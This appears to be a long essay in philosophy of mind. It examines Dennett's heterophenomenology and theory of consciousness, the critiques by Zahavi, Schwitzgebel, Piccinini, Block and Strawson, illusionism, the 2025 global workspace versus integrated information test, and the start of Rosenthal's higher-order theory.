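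A case in Velmans's account of the history of psychology suggests that starting from neutrality need not be much of a handicap. Watson claimed that thinking is only tiny movements of the muscles used in speech. In 1947 a researcher named Smith temporarily paralysed all his muscles with the drug curare and reported afterwards that he had been able to think and remember as usual. Velmans takes this as a refutation of Watson. A heterophenomenologist would begin with Smith's belief that he had been thinking and ask what explains it. If Smith could also correctly describe what had happened around him during the paralysis, the best explanation would be that he had been thinking. Dennett's rule against relying only on oneself would not exclude the result either, because Smith published with colleagues.

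### Husserl and the mammogram

Dennett compared the investigator's neutrality to the *epoché*, a procedure devised by Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical movement of phenomenology in the early twentieth century. But Dennett thought little of the movement, which he described as relying on a special technique of introspection that set aside, or "bracketed," the outer world. He also complained that its members had never agreed on a method. Zahavi (2007), in *Killing the straw man*, says that Husserl and his successors were not doing what Dennett described.

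As Zahavi explains, someone who performs the epoché stops taking the world for granted but goes on looking at it. She attends to how a tree or a symphony appears to her, and asks what consciousness must be like for such things to appear at all. She is not trying to identify her private sensations of the moment. Phenomenologists argued a great deal about Husserl's *Logical Investigations*, but Zahavi knows of none who rejected Husserl's position by claiming to have better introspective evidence. Phenomenologists also considered other people's minds. Max Scheler held that we perceive another person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing, without inferring them from movements of the face.

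Dennett had studied Husserl as an undergraduate, and once said that if his reading was wrong, so much the worse for Husserl. He also said that he could not see how the approach Zahavi favoured differed from heterophenomenology. Zahavi seems to me to have the stronger historical argument, though part of it depends on what "introspection" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a means of learning about one's own current or very recent mental states, and says that no simple characterisation is widely accepted. Attending to how a tree appears might well count as introspection. Even if Dennett misread Husserl, he could still be right about how to study other people.

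Dennett's neutrality is more vulnerable to another of Zahavi's arguments. Dennett begins by leaving open whether a conscious person differs from a zombie, and later denies that there is any difference. Zahavi suspects that Dennett held this view from the start, and that he would not otherwise have found it natural to compare pains with the forest god Feenoman. Dennett justifies neutrality partly by pointing out that people are sometimes wrong about their experience. Zahavi replies that no doctor would stay neutral about whether breast cancer exists just because mammograms sometimes give the wrong result.

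An inquiry can properly start neutral and end with a denial, as a jury does when it acquits someone. Dennett only has to show that his evidence and arguments, not the method itself, led him to his denial. The mammogram comparison is a good reply to his argument from error, since mistakes give us a reason to check particular reports, not to doubt that anyone has experiences. But a doctor can check a mammogram with a biopsy, and there is no comparable test for experience. Nobody can work out how often people describe their experiences correctly without already trusting some of the descriptions.

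### Authority and error

Dennett gave subjects complete authority over how things seem to them, which should reassure anyone who thinks his method dismisses what subjects say. Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, objects that Dennett also held that people are often badly wrong about their experience. Schwitzgebel agrees with this second claim and thinks Dennett should have made it without granting subjects complete authority.

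Schwitzgebel would compare people who describe their experience to witnesses in court, not to novelists. A witness has final authority over what her testimony is, but the testimony may be false. Conan Doyle could not be mistaken about the colour of Holmes's easy chair, because there was no chair, and people who describe their experience could not be mistaken either if they were like novelists.

Dennett sometimes made the weaker claim that reports of experience may be incorrigible, which means that even if one is wrong, nobody could have good reason to correct it. Schwitzgebel imagines that the only person ever to visit a certain island comes back and describes the inside of a flower. Botanists who know very similar flowers on nearby islands, and how an amateur could misperceive the part in question, might reasonably correct her even if she protested. He thinks scientists can correct reports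 of experience in the same way. Dennett seems to correct such reports himself in his demonstration with the playing card.

Dennett replied that subjects are like cavemen who have to describe the modern world in their own vocabulary, and so call a pencil a slender woody plant with a black centre. The comparison is helpful, but it does not support the comparison with novelists, because a caveman's metaphor can fit a pencil well or badly, and he can't make it fit by saying so.

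After a long conversation with Dennett, Schwitzgebel (2007) proposed resolving the difficulty by distinguishing two meanings of "seems" in *Making Sense of Dennett's Views on Introspection*. If a woman says "It seems to me that the Democrats will lose", she is expressing a judgment, and it would be odd to tell her that it doesn't seem so to her, even if they win. If she says that everything seems clear to her within 30 degrees of where she is looking, she may also be expressing a judgment, and she has the same authority over what she judges. But she may instead mean that her visual experience is clear that far out, and then she could easily be wrong. Dennett endorsed this interpretation by email, but in 2012 Schwitzgebel added that he had become less sure that Dennett ought to accept it.

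I think Dennett's doubts were justified. The proposal requires the woman to have a stream of experience that she misdescribes in her judgment, and Dennett held that how things seem to her just is what she judges. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, the philosopher Pete Mandik suggested a view closer to Dennett's, that people misjudge how much detailed information they have about objects at the edge of vision, and that there is no second kind of seeming for them to be wrong about.

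This removes the contradiction, but it also makes the authority trivial. As Piccinini (2009) observes in *Some Questions on Heterophenomenology*, anyone can make an assertion safer by putting "It seems to me that" in front of it. This works for claims about elections as well as claims about pains, so it isn't specific to consciousness. Schwitzgebel agreed in a reply to him. Being the final authority on her own opinions does little to reassure someone who fears that Dennett's method leaves experience out.

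### Reports as measurements

Gualtiero Piccinini opposes a purely first-person science as much as Dennett did, but he does not think scientists should treat every report as the expression of a belief. He sees no reason to assume that someone who presses a button in a signal detection experiment first formed a belief about her experience. Whatever detected the signal may have triggered the press more directly.

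In the thin sense of belief that goes with the intentional stance, people believe whatever they sincerely say they believe. In a thicker sense, a belief is a state that actually occurs in someone's head, and a person may sincerely say something without having the matching belief, perhaps because she is deceiving herself. Piccinini, in *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, thinks that a science of the mind needs the thicker sense, so he rejects Dennett's claim that the step from utterances to beliefs comes before theory.

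He would let investigators infer any mental state that their total evidence supports. When his daughter says she isn't hungry, he may conclude that she isn't or that she dislikes the food, depending on what else he knows. He rarely concludes that she believes she isn't hungry. An experimenter could likewise infer a desire, some information held in working memory or a conscious experience. In *First-Person Data, Publicity, and Self-Measurement*, Piccinini compares people who report on their own minds to measuring instruments. Scientists can trust a thermometer once they have tested when its readings are reliable, and anyone can repeat the tests. If reports are like this, they are public evidence, and Goldman's puzzle disappears.

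Dennett replied that Piccinini had reinvented heterophenomenology without noticing. Marcin Miłkowski defended Dennett in more detail in the discussion below Piccinini's note. He said that Dennett deliberately uses "belief" in a thin sense, because a method for starting a science of consciousness should not decide what kinds of representation the brain contains. This is a good defence of Dennett's neutrality about the brain, but a weaker one of his neutrality about experience. Piccinini's investigator can infer from a report and other evidence that somebody had an experience, much as one infers a temperature from a thermometer reading. Dennett's investigator has to record a belief first, and treats the experience as only one possible explanation of that belief.

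Piccinini can test what his daughter says by offering her something else to eat, but it is much less clear what would test a report of how something feels. *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* (2019) argues that reports must meet at least a minimal definition of measurement to justify claims about consciousness, and that basic problems of method mostly prevent them from justifying such claims. This may be too pessimistic. The first thermometer makers had no correct thermometer to compare theirs with, and improved them by finding out which instruments and fixed points agreed. Scientists can also look for reports that agree with one another, with people's ability to discriminate between stimuli and with brain activity. But Dennett could accept all this agreement and say it shows only which beliefs people reliably form.

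### Can better questions produce better reports?

A report is easier to test when it concerns something the experimenter controls. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. Sometimes they handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at once on only 13% of these trials, and on no more than 26% even when the count included people who said later that they had suspected something. Many participants explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

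Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment but added an interview for some choices. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson had argued in 1977 that people have little access to the processes behind their choices. In the interviews, a trained interviewer helped participants return in memory to the moment of choosing and describe step by step what had happened. The interviewer asked how they had chosen, but not why, and avoided suggesting answers. Participants detected the swap in 80% of the cases with an interview, compared with about a third of those without one.

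This large difference suggests that some of the failures in such experiments come from how the experimenters ask. But the experimenters could check only whether people recognised a photograph. Someone who has just described how she chose a face may remember the face better, and so notice the swap without understanding any better why she liked it. The interviews might also have made people suspicious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that guided recall helps people detect a switch, and weaker evidence that it gives them accurate knowledge of their reasons or of what choosing felt like.

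Another approach, experience sampling, was developed by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt and is meant to reduce the demands on memory. A participant carries a device that beeps at random moments, and after each beep she notes what she was experiencing just before it. An interviewer then questions her about those experiences. Hurlburt and Christopher Heavey call this questioning first-person investigation. Dennett calls it heterophenomenology, because one person is asking another what she was thinking or feeling.

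He can say the same about the guided interviews. Velmans thinks such redescription can become strained, as with the Paris group around Francisco Varela, where both experimenters and subjects believed they were doing systematic first-person research. Velmans concedes that their work might be translated into Dennett's terms, but expects the translation to be clumsier and less true to what they were doing. This is a reason to prefer one description of the research. However, Chalmers admitted he could not find an experiment that Dennett's method forbids, and Velmans's example does not provide one. If better interviews make reports more detailed and stable, critical phenomenologists can use them as better evidence about experience, while Dennett can use the same reports to improve his catalogue of beliefs to explain.

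### How far the neutrality extends

Heterophenomenology is close to neutral as a set of rules for running experiments. A dualist, a higher-order theorist and Dennett can all ask a subject the same questions, record the same answers and leave their disagreement for later. The rules do favour beliefs over other mental states, as Piccinini says, but this commits researchers to little if "belief" is used in the thin sense.

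Dennett also made the stronger claim that people's beliefs about their experience, together with data about their brains and surroundings, are all the data there are and leave out no subjective phenomena. Velmans answers that this is true only if there are no first-person phenomena to leave out. I think he is right. Someone who believes that a pain has a felt quality beyond both what the sufferer believes about it and what an outsider can record will think that Dennett has left out what a theory should explain. That person would consider the data complete only if Dennett's theory were true.

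Critical phenomenology is not neutral here either. Velmans holds from the beginning that reducing experience to facts about brain and behaviour leaves out something important. If he builds this view into the method, it rules out Dennett's theory before anyone has done an experiment. A neutral investigator would record that people believe their experiences have felt qualities, and would leave open whether they are right and whether explaining the belief would be enough. Dennett's procedure is compatible with leaving these questions open, but his claim that the data are complete is not, and he needs his theory of consciousness to defend that claim.

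## What Dennett says consciousness is

Dennett's claim that a catalogue of beliefs leaves nothing out depends on his theory of consciousness. He rejected the idea that the senses deliver their results to a place inside the head where a person experiences them. He thought consciousness was the influence that contents have within the brain, not something further that this influence causes.

### The Cartesian Theater

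Descartes thought that the immaterial mind and the body interact at the pineal gland, near the middle of the brain. Scientists no longer believe in an immaterial mind, but Dennett thought many of them still suppose that a person becomes conscious of a stimulus when, and only when, signals from it arrive at some central place in the brain. He calls this place the Cartesian Theater, and the belief that it exists "Cartesian materialism". Few people would endorse this belief, but Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, say that even those who explicitly reject it are often drawn to it.

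One reason to reject the Theater is anatomical. Separate areas of the cortex specialise in different parts of seeing, and nobody has found a point where all their results come together. Dennett regarded this as a discovery, because surgeons could have opened a skull and found a control room with a tiny operator inside.

Another reason is that an inner audience would explain nothing. If someone inside the head watches the show, a theory must explain how that viewer sees it, and a second theatre inside the viewer's head only raises the same question again. In *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, Dennett (2001) allows a theorist to divide a person into a horde of "homunculi" as long as each is stupider than the whole person. The theorist can then divide these again, until the remaining jobs are so simple that machines could do them. A viewer who appreciates the entire show is as clever as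 the person, so positing one does not divide the person's work into simpler jobs.

Dennett also thought the brain would not need an inner show. When a dog walks behind a picket fence, people see a whole dog, although the fence hides parts of it. Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, suggests that the brain jumps to the conclusion that the dog is whole, without drawing in the hidden parts for anyone to look at. Patricia Churchland and V. S. Ramachandran had argued against him that the brain does "fill in" missing regions, citing experiments on the blind spot, the small area of each eye that has no receptors. In one, a bar that is red at the top and green at the bottom passes through the blind spot. People see a complete bar but no border where the colours meet. Dennett argues that if the brain painted in the gap, every point in it would have to be red or green, or flicker between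 them. But there need be no fact about where the border falls if the brain only concludes that there is one bar, red above and green below.

Dennett admits that experiments could prove him wrong about filling in, and that some of Ramachandran's results count against him, such as reports of red gradually "bleeding into" a gap. Proof of filling in would mean that the brain keeps more detailed pictures than Dennett supposed. It still wouldn't show that there is a Cartesian Theater, because only other unconscious processes might use those pictures.

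### Two coffee tasters

Someone could give up the Theater and still believe that experiences, wherever in the brain they happen, have qualia, meaning properties that are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly known. Dennett attacks this belief in *Quining Qualia* (1988). The title comes from a joke dictionary in which "to quine" means to deny resolutely that something real or significant exists. Dennett grants that conscious experience is real and has properties, but denies that any of them are qualia in this sense.

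Dennett's main example concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep Maxwell House coffee tasting the same from year to year. After six years, both have stopped liking it. Chase says that the coffee tastes just as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or nervous system, so the coffee no longer tastes as it used to. He says he would still love it if it did.

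In the language of qualia, Chase claims that his qualia stayed constant while his reactions to them changed, and Sanborn claims the opposite. But both rely on memory. Chase's qualia might have drifted so slowly that he never noticed, in which case he is in the position Sanborn describes. Sanborn's standards might have shifted while he misremembers how the coffee once tasted, much as adults find the desks in their old classroom smaller than they remember. Or each man might have changed a little in both ways.

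Tests could help. If Chase can't recognise a coffee he tasted a few minutes earlier, nobody should trust his comparison across six years. Finding damage in the pathways leading from Sanborn's tongue would support his story. Such tests work best in extreme cases, because everything a taster says or does results from both his qualia (if he has any) and his reactions to them.

In a harder version of the case, Dennett supposes that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him and salt tastes sour. In time he adapts and passes every test he would have passed before the operation. Physiologists trace the adaptation to the process by which his brain compares present tastes with remembered ones. His qualia might still be abnormal, with his memories changed to match them, or the comparison might happen before the qualia arise and have made them normal again.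 The physiology and everything Chase notices fit both explanations equally well. If he has qualia, he can't find out by introspection whether they are back to normal, so he doesn't know them directly in the way people supposed.

Chase could avoid this result by tying the taste more closely to his reaction, as his wife does when she tells him that disliking the coffee changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might agree, saying that beer stops tasting the way it did at the first sip, so nobody ever learns to like that first taste. But if a change in someone's reactions is enough to change the taste, the taste is not intrinsic. It depends on the experience's relation to other things, much as the value of a ten-dollar bill depends on people's willingness to accept it.

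Chase therefore has to choose, and Dennett thinks most people find they have no settled opinion about which choice he should make. Dennett concludes that the everyday notion of "the way it tastes" is confused, and that the best policy is to say there are no qualia at all.

This argument is strong against anything that is supposed to be both intrinsic and directly known, but weaker against the more modest view that Chase knows how the coffee tastes to him now. His trouble comes from comparing it with coffee he drank years ago, and he could be hopeless at that and still know its present taste. Dennett expects this reply and asks what the knowledge amounts to if it gives Chase no evidence about whether he is in Sanborn's position. A defender of qualia can answer that it was never meant to settle that question, and that the coffee has some taste for Chase whether or not he can compare it with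 anything. But this answer concedes a good deal, because if Chase cannot reliably recognise the taste from one year to the next, it is hard to maintain that he knows it better than anything else.

Sydney Shoemaker offered a milder definition, on which qualia are the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make experiences alike or different. Dennett found this no clearer. He pointed out that some of his visual experiences are alike in making him think about going to bed. He can notice this similarity by introspection, but nobody wants to call that feature a quale. He suspected that anyone who tried to explain why it isn't one would end up appealing to private, ineffable qualities again.

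### Otto and "real seeming"

In *Consciousness Explained*, a character called Otto raises objections that Dennett says he took, with little editing, from arguments with distinguished philosophers. One of their exchanges is about an optical illusion in which coloured lines make a ring on plain white paper appear to glow pink. Otto accepts that there is no pink on the page or in his brain, but he protests that he isn't only saying or thinking that there seems to be a pink ring, because there *really seems* to be one. Dennett calls this supposed extra ingredient "real seeming". He replies that being "of the heartfelt opinion" that something seems pink is the same thing as its really seeming pink.

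The reply is easier to accept with another example, in which someone walks into a room papered with identical photographs of Marilyn Monroe and sees at once that there are hundreds of them. As with the playing card, her eyes pick up too little detail away from the centre of vision to establish this. In Dennett (1993), *Living on the Edge*, Otto argues that since he sees hundreds of sharp Marilyns, and they are not in his brain, they must be in his nonphysical mind. Dennett thinks these sharp Marilyns are nowhere. The visitor has judged that the room is full of sharp Marilyns, and she can make this judgment without hundreds of sharp images in any medium.

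Levine pointed out that Dennett asserted there is no difference without really arguing against Otto here. In *Get Real*, Dennett admits this and tries to supply the argument. Levine had asked how information about an experience reaches the state in which its owner knows about it. Dennett objects that this pictures the owner as waiting somewhere for the information to arrive, which brings back the Cartesian Theater. He would say instead that a person just is a body with the capacity to know and report such things.

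This argument doesn't establish everything Dennett wanted. A distributed brain with no centre could still contain one process that is the experience of pink and another that is the judgment about it, with the first usually causing the second. To rule this out, he has to explain why the first process would not count as conscious until it had produced an effect like that judgment. He tries to do this by comparing consciousness to fame.

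Carman (2007), in *Dennett on seeming*, thinks it is implausible to reduce seeming to judging, because the way things seem to the senses is not a judgment. He accepts that people have trouble describing small details of how things look, but he thinks this shows only that the details are indeterminate, not that there is no seeming apart from judging. Familiar illusions support him. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who has measured them and no longer doubts that they are equal.

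Dennett can answer that such a person still judges that the lines *look* unequal, or that part of her brain goes on treating them as unequal after she knows better. He says that people who find judgments obviously too thin to be sensations are imagining a judgment as a short sentence spoken silently to oneself. A judgment need not be a sentence, and there is no limit to how much it can contain, perhaps more than "an army of Prousts" could write down. He also denies that his view is purely about judging. Pain disrupts whatever a person is doing, and this disruption, which is not a judgment, is a large part of what makes it pain. He would also expect experience to have indeterminate details, because if the brain never settles where the red part of the bar ends, nothing settles it in experience.

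The reply deals with the complaint about thinness, but it also makes the claim that there is no seeming beyond judging much less surprising, because "judgment" now covers states too rich for words, and other effects such as disruption count as well. Carman could accept that such states occur whenever something looks pink, but he would still ask whether their content and effects, however rich, amount to its looking pink. Using the word "judgment" more broadly does not answer that question.

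### Many drafts, and fame in the brain

Dennett's first replacement for the Theater was the Multiple Drafts Model. The brain contains many specialist circuits, which evolved for jobs such as ducking, grasping, recognising faces and picking berries. They work in parallel, and each fixes some content, for example that something is moving on the left or that a face is familiar. Dennett compares the results to fragmentary drafts of a narrative. Most briefly affect current activity and disappear, while others go on to play further roles. No draft is the definitive version, and Dennett argued from timing experiments that there is often no exact moment when a content becomes conscious.

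Dennett came to feel that this model was not vivid enough to compete with the Theater, so he offered another comparison. He says consciousness is more like fame than television. An event has to go through a special medium to appear on television, but a person becomes famous by having effects on enough other people. Similarly, a content in the visual cortex can become conscious while staying where it is, if it has enough influence over memory, speech, planning and the control of the body. Dennett concedes that consciousness can't literally be fame, since famous people need conscious admirers and a theory of consciousness should not assume any. He suggests "clout" as a better word.

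Dennett uses a story about a novelist called Jim to explain why he thinks effects are essential to consciousness. By Tuesday, Jim's first novel has delighted the critics, *Time* has typeset a cover story about him, and Oprah Winfrey has booked him for her show. On Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month nobody pays attention to anything else. Jim had everything that normally leads to fame, but he does not become famous. It would make no sense to say that he was famous for a few minutes without any of the usual consequences, and Dennett thinks it makes just as little sense to say that a content was conscious for a few milliseconds without any of them.

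For this reason he wanted scientists to keep asking "And then what happens?", which he called the Hard Question. Suppose researchers find that certain neurons always fire strongly when people consciously see a face. To explain consciousness, they must still explain what this firing enables the rest of the brain to do, and how.

On this account, consciousness comes in degrees, as fame does. Some patients with damage to one side of the brain can see an object on the opposite side when it is alone but miss it when a second object competes with it. The missed object may still affect their behaviour, and Dennett compares it to a semi-finalist that had some influence but not enough to win. In *Get Real*, Dennett also mentions an experiment by the psychologist Anthony Marcel, in which subjects had to respond to the same stimulus in several ways at once. Normally a person's responses agree about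 how things seem to him. In unusual conditions they can disagree, and Dennett sees no reason to suppose that one of them must reveal what was truly conscious.

Alongside this gradual picture, Dennett kept a much stricter rule, which he called first-person operationalism. Under this rule, a subject cannot be conscious of a stimulus without believing that they are conscious of it. Operationalism defines a thing by the test for it, and here the test is what the subject believes and can report. Rosenthal accepted much of the Multiple Drafts Model but tried to separate it from this rule. Dennett replied that if an event does not affect a person's point of view, nothing justifies calling it conscious.

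The rule and the comparison with fame don't fit together perfectly. If influence comes in degrees, a stimulus could have a lot of it and still fall just short of producing a belief, and it is hard to see why this one effect should matter so much more than the others. Dennett's best defence is that beliefs and reports draw on the whole system. In people, a content that can reach them can usually reach planning and memory too, so beliefs and reports are a good sign of fame. But they can sometimes be wrong as a sign, and the rule allows no exceptions.

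The story about Jim doesn't prove that consciousness is like fame, either. Everyone agrees that fame consists in its effects, but whether consciousness does is in dispute. Dennett argues for the comparison by pointing to what conscious contents do. They stay around, and they let a person reflect, change plans and consider almost anything in almost any way. Dennett says these "merely functional" abilities are the ones consciousness was supposed to provide. He thinks a theory that explains all of them has explained consciousness and can rightly be called a theory of consciousness. In his view, anyone who says something is still missing should be able to say what the missing thing does.

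### Is consciousness a product of culture?

*Consciousness Explained* also claims that human consciousness is too recent for genes to have built it into the brain. Dennett thought that children acquire it largely from their culture, much as a computer acquires software. He adopted Richard Dawkins's word "meme" for a unit of culture that people copy from one another, such as the wheel or the calendar, and called human consciousness "a huge complex of memes".

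A thought experiment suggests how this might work. An early human has useful information in one part of his brain, with no internal pathway to another part that needs it. He has learned to ask other people for help. One day he asks a question aloud when nobody is there, hears it, and finds himself answering. The information has travelled from one part of his brain to the other as sound. With practice he learns to do this silently, and his brain now has a route between the two parts that his genes did not provide.

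Block, in *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, argues that the cultural claim is either false or banal, depending on what "consciousness" means.

- If it means phenomenal consciousness, Block thinks the claim is plainly false. Culture affects experience, as it affects feet: people who wear high heels all day have different feet from people who go barefoot in the Himalayas, but culture did not create feet. Children learn their culture by seeing and hearing, so they must be able to see and hear first. Nobody should seriously wonder whether Helen Keller first tasted or smelled anything at seven, when she began to learn language.
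- If it means access consciousness, dogs have it, because they use what they perceive to guide what they do.
- If it means having thoughts about one's own mental states, a child who says "Carry me, my leg hurts" already qualifies, and Block can't believe there were ever societies whose healthy children were unable to think this.
- If it means thinking of oneself in some sophisticated way, then it does depend on culture, but so does thinking of oneself as the chairman of a department.

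Dennett refused to choose from such a list because he thought the standard terminology of philosophers had old mistakes built into it. In *The Message is*, Dennett (1993) calls that terminology "worse than useless". Block replied that disliking a distinction between two senses of a word doesn't help someone whose claim is false in one sense and banal in the other.

Dennett is more direct in *Get Real*. By consciousness he means cerebral celebrity, and he denies Block's assumption that biology guarantees it. His example is a snake hunting a mouse. The snake strikes using sight or heat sensors, then follows the wounded mouse by smell alone, even if the mouse has died in front of its eyes. It uses only touch to find the head and begin swallowing. Each sense controls one stage of the hunt, and it isn't clear that the *snake* has access to where the mouse is. Dennett proposes that people aren't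 born with all the connections the snake lacks, and that they acquire many of them by learning a language and the habit of talking to themselves.

Dennett also withdrew his earlier remark that nobody can be conscious without the concept of consciousness. Block had emphasized this remark, which Dennett admitted was paradoxical. Dennett now called it "bravado" and said he meant only that consciousness depends on having a certain family of concepts, which need not include the concept of consciousness.

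Dennett's answer describes a claim that is neither obviously false nor banal, and Block had not considered it. But the snake is a poor substitute for the dog in Block's argument, because a dog may well combine its senses much better. Block also cites Eleanor Rosch's research on the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two colour words but remember colours in many respects as English speakers do. This shows that rich colour perception does not depend on a rich colour vocabulary, but it does not test Dennett's claim, since the Dani have a language and a culture. Testing it would require a human being raised in complete isolation, which Dennett says is fortunately an imaginary case.

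Dennett holds that consciousness is a matter of degree, so he could say just that language greatly extends the influence that contents can have on one another. Block could accept that, since he agrees that culture "modulates" cerebral celebrity. The stronger claim, that culture creates cerebral celebrity, goes well beyond the evidence Dennett offers. His comparison of consciousness with fame doesn't need the stronger claim, because contents could compete for influence in a brain without language.

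### Illusionism and the charge of denial

Dennett often compared consciousness to stage magic. Real magic, the kind that breaks the laws of nature, does not exist, and the only magic anyone can perform consists of tricks. *The Magic of Consciousness*, a guide to a filmed lecture of his, gives déjà vu as an example. A brain might contain a mechanism that checks whether something is familiar. Perhaps déjà vu occurs when a signal reaches this mechanism twice, a few milliseconds apart, so that the second copy really is familiar, or perhaps the mechanism just misfires. The person can't tell which happened. If the mechanism misfires, her brain has only made her think she has seen the scene before, but that is enough to produce déjà vu.

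Dennett treats colour in the same way. People who stare at an oddly coloured American flag and then look at a blank screen report seeing a red stripe, and can say where on the screen it seems to be. Yet there is no red stripe on the screen, on the retina or in the brain. Dennett thinks a theory has to explain why people are so convinced that there is one.

In 2016 the philosopher Keith Frankish named this kind of view illusionism and defended it systematically in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. Illusionists hold that experiences seem to have special felt properties but do not, and that science should explain why they seem to have them. In the same journal issue, Dennett argued in *Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness* that scientists should try illusionism first and give it up only if it fails, just as one would look for the trick before believing in real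 magic. In his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he compares consciousness to the icons on a computer screen, which help users by hiding the machine's inner workings.

This was more a change of emphasis than of doctrine. Dennett had already said in 1988 that experience is real and that qualia are not. But "illusion" is a riskier word than "fame" because readers can easily take it to mean that nobody is conscious. Galen Strawson took it that way, and in 2018 he attacked Dennett and others in "The Consciousness Deniers", an article in the *New York Review of Books*. He called their view the silliest claim anyone has ever made and said that if Dennett was right, nobody had ever really suffered. Dennett replied that Strawson had misrepresented him, and that consciousness exists but is not what most people think it is.

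Strawson and Dennett disagree partly because they use the word "consciousness" differently. Strawson means felt experience as he believes everyone knows it, while Dennett means whatever is really going on when people say that they are conscious. Dennett can consistently say that suffering is real and terrible because, on his account, effects such as taking over someone's thoughts and ruining her plans are what make a pain suffering.

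But Strawson also had an argument that does not depend on the word. Suppose a hypnotist makes someone feel intense pain when there is nothing wrong with her body. She is in pain even if we call the pain an illusion, because seeming to feel pain *is* feeling pain. Strawson concluded that any illusion of experience would itself be an experience. Dennett has to reply as he did to Otto, that if seeming is a kind of judging, people can be under the illusion that their experiences have felt qualities without any felt quality being involved. Any problem with the claim that there is no real seeming is therefore a problem for illusionism too, and illusionists must also explain why the illusion is so convincing.

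### The global workspace and the 2025 test

Dennett thought that neuroscientists were moving towards much the same view. In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed that the brain is a society of specialists sharing a "global workspace", from which a content can reach all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache later described how neurons might do this. In their model, attention amplifies the activity representing a content until it spreads across the brain and sustains itself, which makes the content available for memory, evaluation and deliberate action. Dennett traced the idea back to 1959, when John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", imagined the brain as a crowd of demons. In McCarthy's picture, the thought inside each demon is unconscious, and the thoughts they shout to one another are conscious.

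Dennett endorsed this model with some amendments. The "top" in "top-down attention" must not be a central controller, since control comes from many competing processes. A content has to stay active only long enough to become available to other processes, and nothing else needs to build up in the meantime. He thought the most important point, and the hardest to accept, was that being globally available is the conscious state itself, not a cause of it. In Dennett's view, a scientist who accepts the rest of the model but expects availability to produce consciousness as a further effect is "surrendering just when victory is at hand".

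In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published *Adversarial Testing of Global Neuronal Workspace and Integrated Information Theories of Consciousness* in *Nature*. This large study tested the workspace model alongside integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal structure that its supporters expect to find mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither ran the experiments. They showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants looked out for particular targets, so some of the other pictures were relevant to their task and some were not. The researchers recorded brain activity with brain scanners, magnetic sensors and, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull.

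Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, would carry information about what people saw. They also expected a burst of activity there when a picture appeared and a second when it vanished, as the workspace updated. The researchers found information about the pictures in part of the frontal cortex, but little about some features that people could plainly see. The second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory did no better overall. Its supporters correctly predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the picture did, but the sustained synchrony they expected between areas there did not appear.

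These results count more against a specific version of the workspace model than against Dennett. He never said that contents must reach the prefrontal cortex to become conscious. He held that they become conscious where they are, so a feature that shows up only in visual areas could still be conscious if it influenced enough of what happened elsewhere. He had no reason to expect a second burst when a picture vanished, particularly if nobody was paying attention to its disappearance. He would have asked what the long-lasting activity at the back of the brain did for the rest of the system. The experiment provides little evidence about that, because participants responded to targets and did not describe their experience of every picture. It also could not test his claim that global availability is consciousness rather than its cause, because the recordings would look the same either way.

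These results don't refute Dennett's account, partly because it is so unspecific. He never said how much influence a content needs to be conscious, or over which processes, so it is hard to derive a prediction that could be refuted with a brain scanner. The clearest exception is his denial of the Theater, which would be false if researchers found one place in the brain that every content had to reach before it could affect what people say and do.

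## What higher-order theories say consciousness is

Higher-order theorists think a mental state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it, whatever effects the state goes on to have. They therefore do not have to say how much influence makes a content conscious. Rosenthal reaches this view from a few commonsense premises. He then adds the more surprising claim that this awareness is a thought people hardly ever notice having.

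### From unconscious perception to awareness

Until the late nineteenth century, most philosophers believed that all mental states are conscious. If so, explaining what makes a state mental would also explain what makes it conscious. Leibniz, however, thought that some perceptions are unconscious and that others become conscious through a further awareness, which he called apperception. Rosenthal considers this the earliest real higher-order theory, or close to it.

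Rosenthal also begins with unconscious perception, citing masked priming and blindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds the case of D.F., a patient with brain damage who can see colours and textures but not shapes. If researchers ask her which way a slot is turned, she does no better than chance. But when she posts a letter through a slot, she turns her hand almost as accurately as anyone else. Her visual system must register the angle, although she cannot say what it is. If some perceptions are conscious and others are not, something more than being a perception must make a state conscious.

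Ian Phillips and some other philosophers deny that perception is ever unconscious. They point out that a person who says she saw nothing may only be cautious about saying yes, like the cautious listener in a signal detection experiment. Rosenthal answers that a cautious criterion affects what people are aware of as well as what they say. A cautious subject needs a stronger signal to become aware of it at all, so she has fewer conscious perceptions. This is plausible when tiredness or inattention has changed the criterion, but less so when an experimenter pays subjects for each correct "yes", since money might change their answers without changing their awareness. Rosenthal could dismiss such answers as insincere, but he would still need a way to tell whether a change in someone's answers reflects a change in her awareness.

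Rosenthal's next premise is that no state is conscious if its subject is wholly unaware of being in it. If someone said, "I am in pain, but I am completely unaware of being in pain," we would not think she was describing a conscious pain. So a state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. He calls this the transitivity principle, after transitive consciousness, which means being conscious *of* something.

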